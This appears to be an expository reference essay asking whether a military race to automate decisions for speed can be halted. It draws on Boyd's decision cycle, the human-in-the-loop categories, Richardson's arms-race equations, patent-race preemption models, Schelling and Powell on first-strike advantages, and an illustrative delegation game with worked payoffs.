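# Can a Race to Automate for Speed Be Halted Once One Side Is Faster?

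## What a speed race is, and why a lead might make it unstoppable

A speed race is a contest in which rivals keep shortening their reaction times because the faster one gains at the slower one's expense. Stock traders are in one, with computers that compete to react to price changes microseconds before anyone else's. Armed forces may be entering another. Machines react faster than people, so each rival has a reason to hand decisions to them, and that reason may grow once the other side has done so.

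In early 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen were firing missiles and drones at shipping in the Red Sea. CBS News reported that the crews of American destroyers there often had only seconds to decide whether to engage, and with what. An anti-ship ballistic missile flies at about 3,000 miles an hour, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says in Rev's broadcast transcript *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. At that speed, a missile fired from fifty miles away gives the crew one minute to detect it, establish that it is inbound and choose a weapon. The team on the USS Carney had to do this in seconds, according to Task & Purpose. The crews still made the decision themselves. But if an attack left fifteen seconds and an officer's approval took twenty, the ship would be hit unless a machine could fire without that approval.

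### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

The usual vocabulary comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, who divided what a combatant does into four steps called observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means making sense of the observations in light of training, experience and culture. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of briefing slides from 1987, Boyd (2018) advised working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle.

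If one pilot completes the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in four seconds and another takes ten, the faster pilot has already acted twice by the time the slower one acts. The slower pilot's move then responds to a situation that no longer exists, and the slower pilot has to observe and orient again. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes this as how the faster side captures the initiative. A tempo advantage is the ability to observe, decide and act before a rival can respond. Boyd wanted commanders to compress their own time and stretch out the adversary's, so jamming a radar or laying a false trail can gain a tempo advantage without a faster machine.

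A faster side can still make worse decisions. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, stresses that rapidity in Boyd's sense includes knowing when to slow down, and that everything depends on orientation. A machine that goes through the cycle quickly with a wrong picture of the battlefield takes the wrong action sooner. Whether speed makes up for bad judgement varies with the contest, and much of the argument below depends on whether it does.

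A race in speed also differs from a race in numbers, such as the Anglo-German competition in warships before 1914, because speed is an advantage only relative to the rival's. A navy that builds ten more ships has them whatever its rival does. But if both sides in a speed race cut their reaction time from ten seconds to one, neither gains an advantage, and both lose nine seconds in which a person could have stepped in. Budgets limit a race in numbers, while a speed race becomes too fast for people to react long before the money runs out.

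Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, used the word in much this way in 2016, when he said in The Cipher Brief's *From Robots to Satellites* that autonomy is "nothing more than" delegating authority to an unmanned system. He was more exact in an interview published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2020), where he said the machine receives the ability to create its own courses of action and choose among them.

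The degree of delegation depends on where the person stands relative to the decision cycle, or loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. These categories are less distinct in combat, because an operator can interrupt only what lasts long enough to notice. A person on the loop is effectively out of it when an engagement lasts half a second.

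Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Since 2012 the Department of Defense has expressly allowed weapons with a human on the loop to defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the weapons do not select people as targets.

The hardware also doesn't determine whether a person approves each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, but the drone's owner could change that by changing the procedure.

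### What would count as a halt

Halting a speed race can mean that reaction times stop falling, that delegation stops spreading to further decisions, or that people take back decisions machines already make. One can happen without the others. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that warships have carried defences with an automated mode since at least the 1980s. A crew switches the mode on when missiles come too fast or from too many directions, and the machine finds and shoots them down. Forces have seldom used such modes in combat. For about four decades, this kind of delegation has not spread beyond a narrow area, though nobody has taken the decision back from the machine.

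### The argument that nobody can stop

In May 2016 Work asked an audience in Washington what the United States would do if "our competitors go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and if the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". He was asking about a rival that has already handed decisions to machines and wins because they decide first, even though they decide worse. If the machines' decisions were better as well as faster, delegating to them would be an ordinary improvement.

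The argument behind the question has four steps:

1. The faster side wins.
2. People are the slowest link in the decision cycle.
3. Neither side can trust the other to hold back, or check that it does.
4. So both sides delegate, whether or not they wanted to.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Work's question and calls the result an "arms race in speed". The comparison is to biology, where predator and prey each evolve to outrun the other and neither gets further ahead. Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making. Scharre calls the danger a "flash war", an escalation between machines too fast for people to contain, by analogy with stock-market episodes such as the Flash Crash of 2010. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such mechanism,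 according to a summary of Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Political leaders would then be unable to make decisions as fast as their own forces acted.

Each step can be tested against evidence. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), an article on Work's views, gives a milder version of the claim that the faster side wins, which is that success will increasingly depend on making algorithm-aided decisions faster. Contests in which the slower side made better decisions and won would count against even this version, as would cases in which a side could absorb the first blow and lose little by waiting. States with a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, are supposed to be in that position. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a state that fears for its second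 strike is the most likely to accept risky automation. If so, the pressure to delegate varies with how exposed a state feels and is not fixed by the technology.

People are plainly the slowest link in some areas. In Breaking Defense (2016), Work named missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations, though even there he wanted machines to act "within strict boundaries". Elsewhere it depends on how long each step takes. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach its target and a person needs thirty seconds to approve the strike, removing the person shortens the whole process by less than 5 per cent. Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, not merely to decide faster. Automation could also give people more time, as Horowitz and colleagues expect that machines which process warnings more quickly could leave leaders longer to think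 in a crisis. Still, people may become too slow in more cases. A study of warfare in 2050, quoted in Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015), expected the rhythm of battle to move people from in the loop to on the loop in many instances.

The third step, about trust, seems the strongest. An inspector can count missiles, but examining an Altius drone would show only that it can act alone, not whether its owner will let it. States, unlike stock exchanges, have no regulator above them to impose a common limit. This step would be refuted by a way to verify software and procedures, or by a record of rivals who kept to a limit without verification.

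Even if all of that holds, it does not necessarily follow that both sides will delegate everything to machines. Armed forces want to trust their weapons and keep control of their own troops, and Scharre treats these wishes as a real counterweight. They can also choose where and how to use a machine. Strong evidence against full delegation would be a military that knew it had fallen behind in speed, kept its people in the loop and did not lose as a result.

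### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre also denies that there is an AI arms race. Heather Roff objected in 2019 that the phrase misrepresents the competition between countries, and Scharre agrees. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Scharre then applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race by abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. By contrast, one estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

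The estimate is old, and the institutions have changed since then. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for an entire command. But a newer figure would not settle much, because Wallace's test measures spending, and a speed race can happen without any increase in spending. Delegating may require only a change of software or orders. The sceptics are right about the label, but their objection does not refute any of the four steps.

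### Two games that are easy to confuse

Game theory makes the last step of the argument more exact. A game consists of the choices each side has and how much each side values every combination of them. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Such a combination is stable, but it may be bad for everyone.

Let two states, A and B, each choose between keeping people in the loop and delegating. In the tables the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrations. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

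| | B keeps people in the loop | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in the loop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

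Now suppose that a state dislikes relying on weapons it cannot fully control, so that being the only one to delegate is worth less to it than mutual restraint. This is the assurance game, or stag hunt:

| | B keeps people in the loop | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in the loop** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B, and there are two equilibria: both hold back, or both delegate. Which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and delegation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If machines become so fast that a side caught holding back alone suffers badly, and its payoff drops from 1 to −5, restraint is better only when *p* is above seven eighths. Restraint then requires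 more trust than before, even though neither side's intentions have changed. Scharre's advice that governments should stop announcing an AI arms race makes sense in this game, because such talk lowers *p*.

In the assurance game, proof that B is holding back is enough to make A hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would then know it could get a payoff of 4 by racing, so verification helps only if a breach brings a penalty, or if the two sides meet repeatedly and can respond to a breach by racing too.

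In Scharre's account, states want both to keep pace with a rival, which fits the assurance game, and to gain an edge, which fits the prisoner's dilemma, so the account doesn't settle which game they are in. American statements mostly fit the assurance game. Work said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority and worried about competitors who might. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have said that the country may be "compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. But such statements are easy to make, and a state in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to make them. How a state behaves when it is confident that its rival has not delegated lethal authority would be much better evidence.

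Once A takes the lead by delegating, B's best reply in either table is to delegate too. Neither side then gains by taking decisions back alone, so they would have to do it together. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would then be tempted to delegate again, so the agreement would need enforcing. In the assurance game, the agreement would hold without enforcement, as long as each side believed the other had really taken its decisions back.

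## Models of races: when a small lead makes the rival quit

In the two games above, each side chooses once. In a race, each side can watch what the other does and respond, again and again. The oldest mathematical account of this comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out for two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*:

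d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* fatigue, meaning how much a country's own arms slow its further arming, and *g* and *h* are standing grievances. In a speed race, *x* and *y* could stand for how much decision-making each side has handed to machines, and fatigue for its reluctance to give up more control.

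### Sides that react but do not plan

The race settles at a fixed level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. If *k* = *l* = 0.8 and the other four coefficients are 1, two equal sides each follow d*x*/d*t* = 1 − 0.2*x* and stop at 5. If *k* and *l* rise to 1.1, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = 1 + 0.1*x*, which is never zero for a positive *x*, so neither side ever stops. Starting from zero, each reaches about 17 after ten units of time and 64 after twenty. The grievances are the same in both cases and only the strength of the reaction differs, which fits Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

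Richardson tested the equations on the years before 1914. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose with the total, from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. The four points lie almost on a straight line, as they should if reaction outweighed fatigue, but four points are not many. Smith adds that budgets could grow in the same way if each country's arms industry drove its spending and no country was reacting to the others. Later data mostly support the equations only weakly. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

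Since only relative speed counts, it may be more natural for each side to react to the gap, *y* − *x*, than to *y* itself. Richardson considered this version but thought it inadequate because it always settles if there is any fatigue, and arms races do occur. But if delegating one more decision has no drawback, the fatigue terms *a* and *b* are zero, and two equal sides that each want to be slightly ahead will keep speeding up forever. So in this version the race halts only if people mind losing control or delegation has some other drawback.

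Neither version includes anyone who considers where the race is going or whether to stay in it. Richardson knew this and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) called such a treatment a caricature and included a measure of each side's "submissiveness", reasoning that states arm partly to intimidate their enemies. A side that can be intimidated might give up the race, and economists later worked out when quitting would be rational.

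### Why any head start can be enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied two firms competing for a patent worth *V*. Research costs each firm *c* per unit of time. A firm's success rate *μ*, its chance of making the discovery per unit of time, rises with its experience, which is the total time it has spent on research. Its expected profit at any moment is therefore *μV* − *c*, which starts negative and later becomes positive. Both firms work at the same fixed intensity, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter.

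Their first proposition makes three assumptions:

1. Research pays for a firm that is alone in the race.
2. It does not pay for both firms if both continue until one makes the discovery.
3. One firm starts before the other.

If both firms act rationally, the first firm always does the research and the second drops out immediately, however short the first firm's head start. Economists call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity, though "small-lead preemption" is a plainer name.

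The proof works backwards. Suppose firm 1 started a day before firm 2. If both keep going, firm 1 eventually has just enough experience to break even against an active rival, and from then on it will never quit. Firm 2 is still a day short of that level and can expect only a loss, so it quits. A week earlier, firm 1 can foresee that it will soon have no rival, so it is willing to accept a week of losses. Firm 2 can foresee the same thing, so it has no reason to pay for a week of research and then quit. The same argument applies to the week before that, and so on back to the start, so firm 2 never enters.

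Discovery in this model is partly luck, and with a one-day lag firm 2 would be almost as likely to win as firm 1. It still quits, because firm 1 stays a day ahead for as long as both continue, so firm 2 can never become the favourite.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If each firm can make a profit even when the other never stops, neither will quit. The result also depends on neither firm being able to commit in advance to continuing whatever happens. If firm 2 could do so, firm 1 would quit despite its lead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by considering only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no firm relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. This seems reasonable for firms, but a government that has staked its reputation on keeping pace with a rival may be harder to deter.

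Even where preemption works, it only partly halts automation. The follower stops delegating more decisions to machines, but the leader may continue, though perhaps more slowly, and neither side takes back the decisions it has already delegated.

### Two ways to overtake

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog, that is, overtake the leader and not merely win by luck while behind. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

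A small lead need not end a race that has several stages, though a large one still can. For example, a firm may have to make a preliminary invention and then turn it into a patentable design. The preliminary invention comes at random, so the firm with less experience may make it first, and its chance of winning the patent then jumps above its rival's. The rival is now behind and may be the one to quit. Depending on the numbers, the follower may drop out at the start, compete for a limited time, or stay in unless the leader passes the first stage early enough.

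The other way is for each firm to see its rival's progress late. In this version, the research involves no luck. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. A firm two or more steps behind quits, but one that is a single step behind might catch up before the leader notices.

In a simple example, the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the follower knew the leader would take a single step, it would take a double step, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If it knew the leader would take a double step, it would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by not taking a single step. Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable move. In equilibrium, the leader takes a double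 step 60 per cent of the time, while the follower quits 76 per cent of the time and takes a double step the other 24. Racing continues because the leader cannot see what the follower is doing.

A shorter delay lets a smaller lead make the follower quit. If the firms see each other's moves after half a period, and each can take only half as many steps in that time, the follower competes only when it is within half a step of the leader. Halving the delay again halves that distance. As the delay shrinks to zero, small-lead preemption returns, and the follower quits however small the lead.

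A firm can keep racing for a patent after it has already lost, because the US patent office generally publishes an application no sooner than 18 months after its first filing. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, used this delay to identify races. They looked for pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time in which the examiner rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered the invention. By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in a race. The method shows that many rivals carry on to the end, but it can't be used to estimate how often a small lead is decisive because it misses every race in which one firm quit early.

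Military automation is hard to inspect, so its delay is probably even longer. In this model, secrecy keeps followers in the race, and openness could end the race by letting them see that they will not catch up.

Openness matters for a different reason if both sides would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), motivated by AI development, models two firms advancing a technology that may cause a disaster and wipe out both. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has built, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends within a known bound in every equilibrium. If news arrives slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In one numerical example, continued racing would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average,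 but endless racing can be an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 units on average to detect, so even fairly slow detection is enough to rule it out.

The condition gets stricter once each firm suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection can even do harm in the middle range, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see before it stops. Better verification therefore cannot replace some initial trust. As in the assurance game, the outcome depends partly on what each side believes about the other before there is anything to verify.

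### How hard leaders and followers try

Quitting is an extreme response, and a follower might instead stay in and try less hard, or harder. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which progress involves no luck. In this model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it starts from the finish. A side that starts slightly behind but wants the prize much more can therefore win.

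Uncertainty makes the contest last longer. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached much the same conclusion for a race with two equally difficult stages. A firm that falls behind is less likely to win the prize, so it has less reason to keep trying. If the follower catches up, both firms speed up, because the former leader has more to lose and the former follower has more to gain. In all their simulations, a firm that fell behind either reduced its effort or dropped out, although they could construct an example in which it sped up.

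If this pattern carries over to speed races, the most dangerous period is when the rivals are level. Helping the slower side catch up would then make both sides automate faster.

This result may not carry over. Zizzo's laboratory test of the 1987 model, in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for it. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, raises a theoretical objection. In the earlier models with uncertainty, the work a firm has done within a stage does not improve its chances until the stage is complete. In Doraszelski's model, past research keeps adding to the chance of a discovery, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. His example is Intel, which in 2000 responded to a rival's low-power chip by promising to match it within about a year and announcing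 technologies that would put Intel ahead.

A follower can also change its method. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) assumes that the usual approach becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind, since it has more to learn before it can compete. An unconventional approach succeeds less often but costs the same at any distance. Beyond a certain gap, the follower switches to the unconventional approach, and a single success puts it in front. A leader who knows this has less reason to build a huge lead. Similarly, a military force could stop trying to match its enemy's machines and learn to jam them, which takes no further delegation.

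All these models have a prize, and most have a finishing line. Smith notes, citing the historian Joseph Maiolo, that arms races have neither a clear start nor a clear finish. An armed force that is slower this year still exists next year, and it may never learn whether it would have lost. This makes persisting more attractive than in a patent race, and quitting harder to recognise.

### When the follower cannot afford to lose

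Patent races and military races differ most in what happens to the loser. In a numerical example of the two-stage model, the prize is 100, the success rate is 0.2 per period in each stage, second-stage research costs 10 per period, and the discount rate is 0.05. The leader has reached stage two and the follower is still in stage one.

If the follower also reaches stage two, each firm expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 per period while the race lasts. The race ends at a rate of 0.4, since either firm may win, and future gains lose value at a rate of 0.05. Being in stage two together is therefore worth 10 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 22.2, to each firm.

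The follower finishes stage one at a rate of 0.2, so its first-stage research brings in 0.2 × 22.2 = 4.44 per period. If that research costs 4 per period, staying is worth (4.44 − 4) / 0.45, or about 1. The follower stays, because quitting is worth nothing. If the research costs 5, staying is worth about −1.2, and the follower quits. Both firms would still have entered the race at a cost of 5, because whoever finishes stage one first then has no rival, which is worth 40. At that cost, the lead ends the race, much as Fudenberg and colleagues describe.

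The next step is this reference's own extension and not a result from the literature. Suppose that whoever is beaten also loses 100, whether or not it was still racing at the time. A follower that quits now has to wait for the leader to finish and impose the loss. Allowing for the delay, this is worth −100 × 0.2 / 0.25 = −80. If the follower stays, reaching stage two is worth (10 − 20) / 0.45 = −22.2, since the chance of being beaten there costs it 20 per period. At a first-stage cost of 5, staying is then worth

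(0.2 × −22.2 − 5 − 20) / 0.45 ≈ −65.

The follower stays because −65 is better than −80. It would quit only if first-stage research cost more than about 11.6 per period, compared with 4.4 before. A loss far smaller than 100 would also keep it in the race. If research costs 5 per period, any loss above about 8 is enough.

The same numbers also show what kind of game the two sides were in before anyone had a lead. If each decides at the start whether to race, with first-stage research at 5, the values are roughly these, A's first:

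| | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | −64, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, −64 | −35, −35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up 35 worse off than if neither had started. Without the loss, two racing firms could each expect to gain about 7, and one would quit after the first stage. With the loss, both expect to lose by racing, and neither quits.

A lead therefore ends a race only when the trailing side can bear to lose. A firm beaten to a patent has wasted its research budget but can try for another patent. A state that expects a faster enemy to destroy its forces cannot try again, so it will spend heavily for even a small chance of catching up. First-strike models cover the harsher case in which the enemy may attack before the race is over.

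How bad losing is for the follower depends partly on the leader. In the example, the follower stays because withdrawing does not spare it anything. If it could count on losing less than about 82 instead of 100 after withdrawing, then withdrawing would be worth more than −65 and it would quit. A leader that wanted to end the race could offer such terms, but the follower would have to believe that the leader would honour them after winning.

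## Models of conflict: when the slower side must also automate

A state that falls behind in a speed race may not get the chance to catch up, because its rival can attack first. If the side that attacks first does much better than the side that waits (a first-strike advantage), two states may fight even though both prefer peace.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of an attack can reinforce itself. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar just left. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

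*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) models the choice between waiting and attacking first. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and suffering one −*h*. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

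If *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other attacks by mistake. Below that limit both sides wait, and the only danger is the original chance of a mistake. If the chance of a mistaken attack by either side exceeds the limit, both attack at once. Fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger, which surprised people who thought such fear would keep building.

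A faster weapon could still change the outcome by raising *h*. If *h* rises to 0.9, the limit falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, so a rival may become too dangerous to wait for even if it is no more accident-prone than before. The number of chances to make a mistake also matters. If a side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at each turn, the total risk passes 50 per cent at the 35th turn, which machines might reach within a minute. A rival that foresees this attacks as soon as it can. But Schelling also shows that dividing a crisis into more turns makes no difference if the total risk stays the same.

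### False alarms

Fear can build up step by step if the two sides rely on warning systems. A warning system can misidentify an attacking aircraft as a seagull, or a seagull as an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Schelling finds that both can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, with more sensitive systems than either would choose if they could make a binding agreement.

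Shorter reaction times have the same effect. An officer with ten minutes can wait for a second radar to confirm the first, but a machine that has to respond in two seconds must act on the evidence available by then.

An agreement to make warning systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce. Schelling points out that sensitivity depends largely on how long the owner will wait to be sure and what risks it will take in an emergency, and an inspector can see neither. He suggests working on visible things instead. Both sides could buy better warning systems, with the richer side perhaps paying for the other's, or choose forces poorly suited to surprise attack.

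### How large a first-strike advantage has to be

States can bargain as well as fight, and war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Powell (2006), building on work by the political scientist James Fearon, calculates when a first-strike advantage makes a settlement impossible to keep. Suppose a state wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks and *p* − *f* if its rival does, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. No division of the prize will satisfy both sides if

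2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A tempo advantage is not enough to produce an attack when war is very destructive. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, striking first has to raise the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points for an attack to follow, and if war destroys half, no first-strike advantage is large enough. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) also describes crises that are completely stable even though striking first has an advantage.

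Powell argues that even when the condition holds, there are always agreements that both states would prefer to war, because war is destructive. But neither state can commit to keeping them. A state that goes on negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and gives that chance to its rival.

A similar calculation applies when a rival is getting stronger. If waiting would permanently raise the rival's chance of winning by Δ, a sufficiently patient state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize (*d* = 0.2), the threshold is again 25 percentage points. A state that expects its rival's machines to bring a larger gain may therefore attack before the machines are ready, instead of automating or giving way.

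Keeping up can also become intolerable. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered forces that "would have to be ready on an instantaneous basis" against the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wrote that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### How small doubts spread

In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. Delegating decisions to software makes the two especially hard to tell apart, since software that picks targets for a defensive gun might also pick them for an attacking drone.

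A growing advantage for the attacker may not always make matters worse. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage and deterrence requires heavy spending. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less costly. If automation gradually shifts the advantage to the attacker, the worst period may come partway through the shift.

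Jervis thought that states fall into arms races partly because they do not understand the security dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that states may still race even if they understand it. In the model, each of two states decides whether to acquire a new weapon at a cost *c* that only it knows. A state that arms alone gains a small amount *μ*, and a state that fails to arm against an armed rival loses *d*. States with a cost below *μ* always arm. All the others would prefer that neither side armed, but would arm if they were sure the rival would.

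If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, it arms when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, *d* is 10 and *μ* is 0.4. Only 5 per cent of states always arm, but a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 leads every state with a cost below 0.88 to arm, which raises the share to 11 per cent. Arming is then worthwhile for states with costs below 1.46, or 18 per cent of them. The share then rises to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Every state arms, although 95 per cent of them would have held back if they had been sure their rival would too.

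The spread continues only if there are always states slightly more reluctant than those already arming. If almost all of the other 95 per cent had costs above 4, hardly any would be below 0.88, and the spread would stop at the first step. A strong and widely shared reluctance to let machines decide could have this effect, even if a few governments did not share it.

The spread also depends on doubt on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that restraint is possible if everyone knows one state's true cost and that cost is high enough, so one government could in principle stop the process if it could prove its reluctance.

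Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talking helps, even though every state wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. The most reluctant states send a friendly message and mean it, while the most aggressive send the same message to catch others unarmed. States in between, which care most about matching their rival, send a tough message. If both states send tough messages, both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not among the most aggressive. If one message is tough and the other friendly, both arm. If both messages are friendly, the reluctant states hold back and accept a small risk of having been deceived.

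This works because the states in between have identified themselves. The states that sound friendly are now a few aggressive ones and many reluctant ones, and the spread stops at the gap between them. If aggressive states are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. But a state that sounds friendly may be lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

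Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. It also does not solve the problem of false alarms, because a peaceful state can still misread its radar.

A more convincing signal is to give up the ability to attack. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) consider states that can attack only if they have mobilised, so staying unmobilised proves peaceful intentions. If aggressive states are rare enough, the most reluctant states risk staying unmobilised, and peace survives between two states that both want it as long as at least one does so. Keeping people in the loop doesn't send this signal, because outsiders can't see it.

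### A delegation game

The next game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states each choose between human control and delegation. A state that delegates alone gains *g* from its speed, and its slower rival loses *s*. If both delegate, neither is faster, and these effects cancel out. Each state that delegates also causes accidents with an expected cost of *a* to both sides, for example by starting a fight that neither wanted. A's payoff comes first:

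| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −*s* − *a*, *g* − *a* |
| **A delegates** | *g* − *a*, −*s* − *a* | −2*a*, −2*a* |

Accidents caused by B's machines harm A whatever A does, so they don't affect A's choice. A only has to weigh the harm from its own machines' accidents against the value of speed. If B has kept human control, A delegates when *g* is greater than *a*; if B has delegated, the condition is that *s* is greater than *a*.

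With *g* = 4 and *s* = 6, the accident cost determines which game the two states are in:

| Accident cost *a* | Delegating alone | Keeping human control alone | Both delegating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −7 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | −1 | −11 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 7 | −3 | −13 | −14 | Human control is better whatever the rival does |

When one state has already delegated, the other follows if *s* exceeds *a*, as it does in the first two cases. At *a* = 5, the second state is better off following even though this leaves both at −10, because staying slow would leave it at −11.

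The leader would return decisions to humans only if *g* is less than *a* and it can see that its rival has not automated. At *a* = 1 it would rather keep its lead. At *a* = 5 it would gain by returning decisions to humans, but only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to still be under human control. It also has to act soon, because the rival has a strong incentive to automate too.

The leader may also be the only side that delegates. Suppose the slower state has a second-strike force and can wait, so that *s* is only 2, while *g* is 4 and *a* is 3. The leader gains 1 by delegating. The follower stays slow because that gives it −5, while delegating too would give it −6. As in small-lead preemption, one side gives up the race, but here it does so because it can tolerate being slower.

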